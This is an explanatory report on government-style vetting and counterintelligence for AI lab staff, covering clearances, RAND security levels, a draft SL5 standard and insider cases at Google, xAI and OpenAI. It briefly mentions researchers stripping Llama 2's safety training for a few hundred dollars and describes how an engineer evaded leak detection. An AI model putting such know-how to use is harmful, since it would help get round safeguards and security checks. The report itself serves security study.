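# Government-style vetting and counterintelligence for AI lab staff

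## What government vetting consists of, and why AI labs are considering it

Personnel vetting is how an organization decides whom to trust with its secrets and keeps checking whether those people are still trustworthy. The federal government has the most elaborate vetting system in the United States. It built the system to protect classified information, which is material that officials have formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. Vetting is one part of counterintelligence, the work of detecting and defeating the efforts of foreign intelligence services.

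Since about 2024, security researchers and former employees of AI companies have argued that the firms building the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need something similar. They are concerned about insiders, people with authorized access who could misuse it deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness.

### How a clearance works

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The three levels are based on how much a leak could harm national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), much of which concerns intelligence sources and methods, requires a further approval. A Top Secret clearance with SCI approval is usually shortened to TS/SCI. Even then, a cleared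 person may see only the information their job requires, a rule known as need-to-know.

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a company doing classified work for one, has to sponsor them for a job that requires it. More than 100 departments and agencies take part in the process, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Director of National Intelligence oversees it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) performs about 95 percent of the background investigations, and most agencies then decide whether to clear their own employees. DCSA also decides for much of the defense workforce, so it makes 85 percent of all clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

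Government vetting consists of five measures, which a candidate meets roughly in this order. In the background investigation, investigators collect records about the candidate and interview people who know them. In adjudication, an official weighs the findings against written criteria and decides whether to grant access. Some agencies, chiefly in intelligence, also require a polygraph test, often before that decision. An examiner records the candidate's breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning and looks for signs of deception. Continuous vetting runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records for as long as the person has access. An insider-threat program combines personnel, security and computer records to find insiders who may do harm.

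The government counts people eligible for a clearance separately from those "in access", because many stay eligible after they leave the job that required access. In fiscal year 2019, 4.2 million people across the whole government were eligible and 2.9 million were in access, according to official figures reported in *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021) by ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers. A more recent ClearanceJobs article gives about 5.5 million eligible in early fiscal year 2026 and 2.2 to 2.4 million in access, based on the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review* (2026). These newer figures cover only the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. All of these counts are rough. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete.

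### What a lab has to protect

An AI lab has two main kinds of secret. The first is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organization RAND, explains why stealing them is so profitable. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief can also remove the safeguards. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, said his research group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public, for a few hundred dollars.

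The second kind is algorithmic secrets, the methods and know-how that let a lab build a better model from the same computing power. These are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so there is no single file to guard. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

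A lab can keep its weights behind software that lets staff use a model without copying it, as RAND recommends. But it has no comparable way to protect what a researcher remembers, so keeping algorithmic secrets depends much more on the people it hires.

### How an adversary gets to staff

RAND's study lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Most are technical, but five are in the human intelligence category, which covers attacks that work through people.

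The first is bribery, which RAND defines broadly enough to include favors and persuasion. The recruiter doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign state, and the employee may not realize that anything is wrong. For example, the recruiter might simply offer to pay the employee to "try out" a new product. The recruiter can also fit the story to the target's beliefs, such as by telling an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a plan to slow it down.

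In extortion, an adversary threatens the employee or their family. The adversary can create leverage by getting the employee to do one small improper thing, such as copying a file, and then threatening to expose it unless the employee does more.

Candidate placement means recruiting and training a person before getting them hired. It is slow and expensive, but employers in the same field look for similar things, so a state can prepare a strong candidate before choosing a target.

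Pressure can also fall on the organization as a whole. An investor might promote a partnership that gives an outside firm legitimate access, for instance by having the lab adopt that firm's software. The organization's own leaders can also agree to give access, often in secret, and background checks on ordinary staff would do little to prevent that.

RAND's examples come largely from governments. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Marcus Klingberg passed research on chemical and biological weapons to the Soviet Union while he was deputy head of an Israeli research institute. Both had employers that took vetting seriously, so their cases are evidence that human-intelligence attacks can succeed and that vetting can miss them. They are weaker evidence of how often anyone tries such attacks on companies. RAND interviewed 32 experts, only two of them specialists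 in insider threats. Their estimates of how feasible human-intelligence attacks are varied widely, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Anthropic warned investors about two of these routes before its stock market listing in November 2026. In a filing, it said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). It also said that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

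### Security Level 5

RAND's study also defines five security levels, each meant to counter a stronger attacker than the last. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

SL5 covers staff because an attacker needs only one way in. According to RAND's analysis, extra spending against hackers does not make up for a gap in defenses against bribery or planted employees. The personnel measures therefore increase with the levels. The Level 2 threat model does not include insiders. Level 3 requires an insider-threat program, and Level 4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and the vetting of investors. Level 5 requires supervised physical access for everyone and protection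 equivalent to the government's requirements for TS/SCI material.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most hurt productivity and office culture. For example, they disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some thought a lab could not be secure unless it cut the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

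A group that includes lab decision-makers and security specialists has since tried to turn the definition into a plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group aims to let US labs implement SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It has a working party on personnel security and has proposed five tiers of staff access, called Sensitivity Levels.

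### Government clearances and private secrets

Clearances protect classified information, but most of what a lab holds is unclassified. The lab guards its model weights and training methods as trade secrets. A researcher on a purely commercial model does no classified work, so no agency has grounds to sponsor a clearance.

Some lab employees hold clearances because their company works for the government. These clearances govern access to the government's files but give employees no right to see the lab's model weights. The lab's own managers still decide who can see them.

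RAND's description of SL5 calls for protection "equivalent" to TS/SCI but doesn't specify how a private company would provide it. A lab could imitate the government's measures as an ordinary employer, but it would lack the government's legal powers and access to intelligence records. Alternatively, the government could extend its own system to private research. The National Security Agency is reportedly considering this for AI work on cryptography (Constantin 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*).

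### The early calls for stricter vetting

In his February 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that most labs were between Levels 2 and 3. He had left Anthropic two years earlier, so this was an outsider's estimate. If he was right, those labs were not yet fully secure even against a disgruntled employee, let alone one working for a foreign intelligence service.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most sweeping demand later that year in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets and that the labs did almost no background checks. He called for "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances", constant monitoring, strict separation between projects and reduced freedom to leave. He argued that only the government had the legal authority and experience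 to protect secrets from a determined state.

Aschenbrenner's own evidence is more mixed on that last point. He notes that quantitative trading firms, without using clearances, keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He takes this to show that labs could handle ordinary commercial espionage by themselves. The case for government vetting then depends on how hard a state such as China would try to steal AI secrets, and he expected that effort to increase sharply once its leaders grasped the value of advanced AI.

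He also answered the objection that security would slow research. A 10 percent slowdown might hurt one lab against its rivals, he wrote, but the country would do better if every lab accepted it, because working at 90 percent speed is better than losing the lead to spies. That comparison assumes that nearly everything would leak without the measures and that they would stop nearly all of it. If vetting stops only some of the leaks, the slowdown is harder to justify, and the value of vetting depends on how well each measure works.

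Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, offered a narrower plan in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). He proposed that two federal agencies, DCSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. He wanted it to balance security against the speed of hiring, and he acknowledged that it might need exceptions to employment law, citing the US nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent. Separately, key industry staff would get clearances faster so that the government could share classified warnings about threats with them. His plan avoids much of the mismatch because it does not rely on clearances to protect a company's property.

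The labs have changed since those proposals. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to monitor risks among its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. A company's description of its own checks is weak evidence of how thorough they are, but Aschenbrenner's picture of labs with almost no checks is out of date. The debate has shifted toward what kind of vetting labs should do and whom it should cover. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, for example, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) favor risk-based checks that would let US labs keep recruiting researchers from abroad.

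### An example lab

A hypothetical lab with invented staffing numbers illustrates the scale of the problem. Of its 5,000 staff, 200 are weight custodians, whose jobs give them direct access to the stored weights of the most sensitive models. Another 2,000 are researchers and engineers who have deep access to unreleased models and know many of the algorithmic secrets. These two groups fill the lab's 2,200 sensitive posts, and non-citizens hold 40 percent of those, or 880.

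The lab has 200 custodians, far more than the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted. Cutting that number would reduce both the risk and the amount of vetting. The same approach would help less with the 2,000 researchers, although Aschenbrenner thought that probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough.

An extra 2,200 cases would add little to the federal system's workload. DCSA completed more than 2.6 million background investigations in fiscal year 2025, so the example lab would have increased that total by less than a tenth of one percent, though many of those investigations were less thorough than a Top Secret case requires. Eligibility is the larger obstacle. Staff who work only on the lab's commercial models have no classified job for which an agency could sponsor them, and the 880 non-citizens could not normally obtain a clearance even if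 they had such a job.

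## Known cases of spying and theft by staff at AI companies

Three people who worked at large AI companies have been publicly accused of taking secrets or trying to: Linwei Ding at Google, Xuechen Li at Elon Musk's xAI, and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. A jury convicted Ding. Li faces a civil suit, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single criminal charge.

An employee's motive affects which checks might work. An employee working for a foreign government may have contacts or payments to hide. One about to join a rival may show nothing unusual until they copy many files shortly before resigning. One who hopes to start a company with stolen files may have an undisclosed second job.

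### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that helped graphics processors run machine-learning jobs more efficiently, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). The files he took covered Google's own AI chips, its graphics-processor systems and its specialized network cards. They contained know-how for building the data centers that train large models, so anyone who received them would still have had to build the machines and train a model.

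From May 2022 to April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said he began while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. The company, Rongshu, offered to make him its chief technology officer (Business Today, 2026). In 2023 he founded his own firm in China, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

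According to the original indictment, from March 2024, Ding long evaded Google's leak detection by pasting text from its files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. Google first became suspicious in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the material. Google searched his older network activity and found the earlier uploads only after learning, at the end of that month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The indictment also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on days when he was in China.

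A background investigation in 2019 would probably have found none of this, because the copying began three years later. Google had better chances to detect it after hiring him. It could have required staff to disclose outside jobs and checked public company records, or compared badge scans with login locations. Closer monitoring of uploads to personal accounts might have caught him in 2022.

The criminal case shows how hard it is to prove that an employee stole for a government. Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, then expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft. Ding's lawyer told the jury that for months his client had "intended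 to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026.

In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's seven convictions for espionage and upheld the seven for theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he said he planned to help China reach internationally competitive computing power. But Ding applied at the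 end of 2023, months after the main series of uploads.

Chhabria sentenced Ding in September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned Zhisuan, a Chinese startup investor called MiraclePlus, and three related funds and companies. It used a law that covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant trade-secret theft and does not require an espionage conviction.

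### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI sued Li in federal court in California in August 2025. He was an engineer who had helped develop the company's Grok chatbot, so he worked much closer to the models than Ding did. According to xAI's complaint, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage in July 2025, shortly before he resigned. By then he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. The complaint alleges that he renamed files and deleted his browser history to hide the copying, and that he later admitted taking the material.

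xAI says it discovered the copying some two weeks after he left, during a review of logs from its security software. The software had therefore recorded the transfer without stopping it. A block on copying to personal storage might have prevented the loss, and so might an immediate review of the logs when a researcher with this much access sold stock or gave notice. A background investigation would have had little to find, since changing employers is legal and common in the industry.

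The judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its files. xAI also sued OpenAI, but Lin dismissed that suit with leave to amend in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. Li's alleged motive was to take his knowledge to a rival, rather than to gather it on a rival's behalf.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

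Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He was on a product team, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors allege that on about September 28, 2026, he hid a recording device behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port.

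Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, which executives used for internal leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. Discussions there often covered unreleased research, product plans and technical progress, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). A bug in such a room could collect algorithmic secrets without accessing the systems that protect files.

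*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the FBI's evidence. About six weeks before the device appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal OpenAI assistant which rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to work out how to build a continuous audio recorder, encrypt its memory card and add live listening. Prosecutors have not charged her. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room on ten days that month.

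Staff found the device on September 30, about two days after it was installed. OpenAI had no camera in the room, so it put one in, which recorded Alfozan looking behind the television on October 5. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board with his wallet and ID. He later sent the company a list of items missing from the bag, but the list did not include the board. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

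Nobody has shown publicly that the device captured a conversation. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files on it. The company has said it found no sign that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

Some evidence suggests a Saudi connection, though the defense disputes what it means. Prosecutors say Alfozan often exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in the kingdom. When the royal asked when Alfozan would leave OpenAI, Alfozan said he would wait until his stock vested, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Investigators also found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", with items such as finding an apartment. He had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for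 October 12, when he was due to start parental leave.

After the arrest, Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country without him. Prosecutors say the Saudi government had paid for their original tickets, and that a Saudi military official booked new ones when that flight fell through. Alfozan's lawyer says the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. All of this could mean that Alfozan was working for the Saudi government, or that he was moving home to a new job with help from well-connected relatives, although the second explanation would not account for a hidden microphone.

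Officials announced the arrest as a national-security matter, but the only charge is under the federal Wiretap Act and carries a maximum of five years in prison. The act prohibits secretly recording a conversation, regardless of who benefits. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse initially kept Alfozan in jail because he was troubled by the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay any bond the court set. On November 24 he released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

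The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cited CNBC. A day after the judge allowed his release, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, and a hearing was set for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

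If the allegations are true, the simplest earlier defense would have been a locked door or a camera in a room where executives discussed secrets. Regular searches for hidden devices would also have helped, though OpenAI did find this one quickly. The questions to the internal assistant look suspicious in hindsight, but many employees need to know where a visitor's meeting will take place. A government-style requirement to report foreign contacts might have revealed the messages with the royal if Alfozan had reported them honestly, but OpenAI would have learned mainly that someone abroad was offering a sought-after engineer a job.

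### Applicants under false identities

North Korea has placed large numbers of IT workers in remote jobs at US companies under stolen or invented identities. The workers send much of their pay to the North Korean government. Accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running, so that the workers appear to log in from American homes.

In July 2025 a federal court sentenced one such accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison after she pleaded guilty. The Justice Department said her operation had used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, reached 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. People who gain access through such schemes can also steal secrets. In a separate case announced in June 2025, prosecutors alleged that an overseas participant in a similar scheme had taken export-controlled data from a California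 defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to resist hackers, described in 2024 how it had hired one of these workers. The applicant passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because he had stolen the identity of a real American. KnowBe4 caught him when his work laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. An in-person identity check before hiring would have had a much better chance of stopping him than a deeper search of the victim's records.

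Anthropic's warning to investors about applicants using false identities is weak evidence of how common the problem is at frontier labs. In the sentence Constantin quotes from the 2026 filing, Anthropic does not name a country or say that any such applicant was hired. Companies also have a legal incentive to list risks broadly before selling shares. A lab that hires researchers in person is probably harder to infiltrate this way than a company with fully remote staff, though its contractors may still work remotely.

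### Pressure on staff from outside

An adversary can also target employees who have done nothing wrong. In November 2026 US prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a Russian national, with acting as an agent of Russia, interstate stalking and other offenses. The indictment does not name the defense technology company where his alleged targets worked, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that it is understood to be Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

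D'iu's handlers allegedly recruited him on Telegram and paid him $45,000 in cash. They sent him profiles of employees, with home addresses, relatives, career histories and assessments of each person's "strengths and weaknesses". He posed as a food delivery driver to check who lived at the addresses. At cafés near the Palo Alto office, he photographed employees' laptop screens and carried equipment that his handlers could use remotely to collect data from people nearby. The court filings do not indicate whether the handlers obtained any data.

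Police learned of him after he followed an employee by car for nearly 30 miles, until she called 911 and found a patrol car. When officers contacted him, he said he had wanted to ask her on a date. He then changed cars, left California for several weeks and came back. Palantir's security footage showed his rental car outside the office on earlier days and possibly two other attempts to follow staff.

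More thorough vetting of Palantir's employees would not have stopped D'iu. A company has a better chance of stopping this kind of surveillance if staff know where to report strange encounters and someone compares the reports, since a single report could look like ordinary harassment. The profiles are still relevant to vetting because they list people's relatives and weaknesses, which a recruiter or blackmailer would want to know. However, Martin describes surveillance and stalking but no attempt to recruit an employee.

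### Sorting the cases by motive

Government direction is clearest in the cases involving outsiders. The North Korean workers earn money for their government, and D'iu allegedly took orders from Russia. In the three insider cases, no court has found that a government directed the employee. The judge in Ding's case rejected the claim that he knew or intended that his theft would help China's government, and prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with working for Saudi Arabia.

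Li's case is the clearest example of an employee allegedly taking files to a rival. Ding's case mainly fits personal gain, since he wanted to build his own company, although he also had an offer from Rongshu. Alfozan's alleged motive is unclear. The Saudi royal was recruiting him for a job, and a new employer with royal backing could be both a commercial rival and an arm of the state. A vetting officer who found such an offer would have the same trouble identifying the motive.

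The cases are more alike in their timing than in their motives. Ding made his last downloads shortly before resigning, Li allegedly copied files when he already had another job, and Alfozan was about to leave for Saudi Arabia with no return ticket. Labs have good reason to watch file transfers and unusual access more closely when people prepare to leave. But Ding had started downloading files about 19 months before he resigned, so monitoring that began when he gave notice would have been too late for most of them.

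### What the known cases leave out

Three cases are far too few to estimate how many spies work at AI labs, and nobody knows what share of spies the companies catch. Three known cases imply about six in total if companies catch half, and about 60 if they catch one in twenty. The public record fits both assumptions, so any figure for the share of staff who are spies is a guess.

Known cases also overrepresent clumsy methods, because those leave evidence. Ding left upload logs, and Alfozan allegedly left a circuit board behind a television. A researcher who memorized a training method and described it to a foreign contact would leave no such evidence. A competent intelligence service would prefer methods like this, so the lack of a proven state-directed theft by lab staff is weak evidence that none has happened. Some employers may also dismiss suspects quietly to avoid publicity, and those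 cases never reach court.

The delay between a theft and an indictment keeps further cases out of public view. Ding was indicted almost two years after his first uploads. If that is typical, a theft that began at a lab in late 2026 might not become public until late 2028.

The sample also cannot show which employees pose the greatest risk. Ding and Alfozan are both foreign nationals, and Alfozan's arrest set off a debate about foreign staff at the labs. But many AI researchers come from abroad, and investigators may look harder at people with foreign ties, so a few cases cannot show that non-citizens steal more often than citizens.

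Seniority and access are just as uncertain. None of the three is known to have taken the weights of a frontier model. At the example lab, a product engineer like Alfozan might well be among the 2,800 people outside the sensitive posts. A program that vetted only the other 2,200 would then not have vetted him, even though he could allegedly enter a room where executives discussed the company's most valuable secrets.

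## Deciding which jobs need vetting and how deep it should go

If a lab vets only the people in obviously sensitive posts, it can miss someone like Alfozan. If the example lab investigated all 5,000 of its staff in depth, more than half of that effort would go to people outside those posts. The government handles this trade-off by rating jobs before it investigates people, a step called position designation. An agency estimates how much damage someone in the job could do, and the rating determines how thoroughly investigators examine whoever fills it.

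### How the government rates jobs

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015) defines a national security position as one whose nature would allow its holder to materially harm national security. Agencies sort these positions into three levels by how much damage the holder could do. The damage could be significant or serious in a noncritical-sensitive job, exceptionally grave in a critical-sensitive job, and "inestimable" in a special-sensitive job. Jobs that need a Secret clearance are normally noncritical-sensitive, those that need Top Secret are critical-sensitive, and those that need SCI access are special-sensitive.

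A job can be sensitive even if it involves no classified information. The critical-sensitive level includes people who could compromise dangerous pathogens on their own or exploit critical infrastructure without detection. It also includes people with unlimited access to and control over unclassified information, such as a company's proprietary data, if disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage. That description would fit a weight custodian well if stolen weights could do that much harm. But the regulation applies to jobs in the executive branch, and agencies may extend it to contractors. A lab working on its own commercial models could use it only as a template.

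The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, provides software that guides officials through the rating in four steps, starting from the written job description. According to OPM's *Position Designation Tool*, officials also rate many jobs for "public trust", meaning the harm that misconduct could do to the government's integrity and efficiency. OPM also distinguishes degrees of supervision, from constant review by a technical expert to occasional review by a superior who probably lacks the relevant expertise. A lab could consider supervision too, since a researcher who needs a colleague's approval for every file transfer can do less harm alone.

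The definitions of damage are the weak part of the system. OPM describes exceptionally grave damage as "extremely serious harm" and inestimable damage as harm "too severe to be computed or measured", so two officials could easily rate the same job differently. The choice between the top two levels, critical-sensitive and special-sensitive, has little effect on the investigation, because both lead to the same one. The government is moving from five tiers of investigation to three (low, moderate and high), and the Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model* puts both levels in the high tier. The change was still unfinished in mid-2026, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (2026), an article on a job board for cleared workers.

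Agencies also have to update a job's rating when its duties change. If the new rating calls for a deeper investigation, the agency must start one within 14 working days and decide whether the current holder can stay in sensitive duties meanwhile. An agency can fill a critical-sensitive job before the investigation only in a documented emergency, and it can never fill a special-sensitive job before the investigation. Both rules would be awkward for a lab that hires quickly and often moves people between projects.

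### The SL5 Standard's five levels

The SL5 Task Force has adapted this approach to AI labs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary draft standard, version 0.1, that adds requirements for SL5 to a federal catalog of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

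Under the Sensitivity Level (SenL) scheme, a lab rates every job from SenL-1 to SenL-5 and reviews the rating each year and whenever the duties change significantly. The rating depends on access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", the frontier models the lab has decided need SL5 protection. The levels range from SenL-1 for jobs with ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of model weights.

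| Level | Screening | Duties that begin at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | "Private SF-86" form | Sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form | Report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Same form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Give notice of travel and acknowledge rules requiring two people to approve critical operations |
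| SenL-5 | Same form and interviews | Follow special custodian procedures and accept restrictions after leaving the lab |

The Private SF-86 is modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire for a government clearance, but the lab relies on sources a private employer can lawfully use. Requiring the private version from everyone is stricter than federal practice. The government has long used three forms for different kinds of jobs and reserved the SF-86 for national security positions. It has begun to introduce a single consolidated questionnaire, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026), a progress report from the Performance Accountability Council (PAC), which oversees federal vetting reform.

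Labs would also rescreen people more often than the government does. The interval shrinks from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5, and a promotion to a higher level or a warning from monitoring triggers an extra screening. DCSA (2026) requires cleared contractor staff to submit an updated questionnaire every five years, with continuous vetting in between. At the standard's intervals, the example lab would do between 3,300 and 4,600 rescreenings a year, depending on how many people are at each level, compared with 1,000 on a five-year cycle.

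The rescreening intervals differ little, so a custodian would be rescreened only about 1.4 times as often as a receptionist. The levels differ more in their interviews, duties and monitoring. At the lowest level, monitoring consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while a custodian's activity on the most restricted systems gets intensive scrutiny. The duties that start at SenL-3 are the most relevant to the known insider cases. They would have covered Ding's second job and Alfozan's alleged foreign contact, but only if their employers had rated the two men's jobs that high.

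The strictest rule covers entry to "Red Zones", the hardened areas that contain all the hardware and access points of the isolated network where the lab develops, trains and uses covered models. Only SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Read literally, a researcher who works on the network every day would need either a custodian's SenL-5 clearance or a permanent escort.

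The SL5 Task Force updated the online edition in June 2026, according to its *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*. That edition's screening rules, in *Personnel Screening*, focus on people with unescorted access to "Weight Enclaves", the smaller, more restricted parts of the network that hold the weights. If the task force narrowed the entry rule in the same way, far fewer people would need SenL-5.

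### The authors' doubts about private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues call their framework the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearances, but they are not sure it is strong enough. They describe private vetting as "inherently limited" and ask whether labs can reach SL5 without government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal authority. Partly for this reason, they require two people, including at least one SenL-5 custodian, to authorize operations on the weights.

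The online edition gives labs two options: use the SenL framework by themselves, or form a partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides who gets access. The SL5 Task Force expects the partnership to give the strongest assurance, and it describes vetting at the highest levels as "an active area of research". Its *Open Questions* adds two practical problems: how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether labs can monitor staff as planned in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

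These doubts are well founded. The framework draws on the judgment of experienced security staff, but the standard gives no evidence on how often a disclosure form or an interview would expose a spy.

### Covering everyone, certain access or certain subjects

A lab has to choose whom to vet as well as how many levels of vetting to use. It could vet everyone, only people with certain kinds of access, or everyone who works on certain subjects.

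Vetting everyone leaves no unvetted jobs for an adversary to target. A product engineer, an assistant or an office manager may overhear discussions or enter rooms that their job title would not suggest. Vetting everyone also lets people change teams without waiting for a first investigation. The government is moving toward this approach for light checks. PAC's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* describes plans to extend continuous vetting to people in low-risk federal jobs during fiscal year 2027.

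The case against blanket coverage is much stronger for deep vetting than for light checks. Interviewing every employee's references would slow all hiring and intrude on the private lives of many people who have access to little worth stealing. It would also produce more false suspicions, because investigators would examine more innocent people. And it would do little about carelessness, because an honest employee who talks too much would pass a background investigation. Experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in 2025 considered human intelligence their biggest concern, but they particularly feared that staff would reveal secrets by accident in casual conversation or at conferences.

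Deciding whom to vet based on their access focuses the effort on the people who could do the most damage. The lab can list these people using its own records of who has permission to do what, and the list gets shorter whenever the lab withdraws someone's access. This works well for model weights, which a lab can keep on a limited set of servers.

Choosing whom to vet by their access to the model weights works much less well for protecting algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. Their workshop participants pointed out that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer, the design used in most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Engineers need many of these ideas to do their jobs, and executives see them in presentations. A list of people with access to the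 weights would therefore leave out most of the people who could give away the lab's methods.

That gap could be harmful. A stolen model is useful immediately, but a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward. The thief needs enough computing power and skilled engineers to use the method, so the danger comes mainly from large states and rival labs.

Subject-based coverage addresses this by vetting everyone who works on a particular secret, whatever systems they use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it in the highest of their five security levels for algorithmic insights. At that level, specific insights would be open only to people cleared by one national government or vetted to an equivalent standard, and people on the most sensitive projects would work on only one such project at a time.

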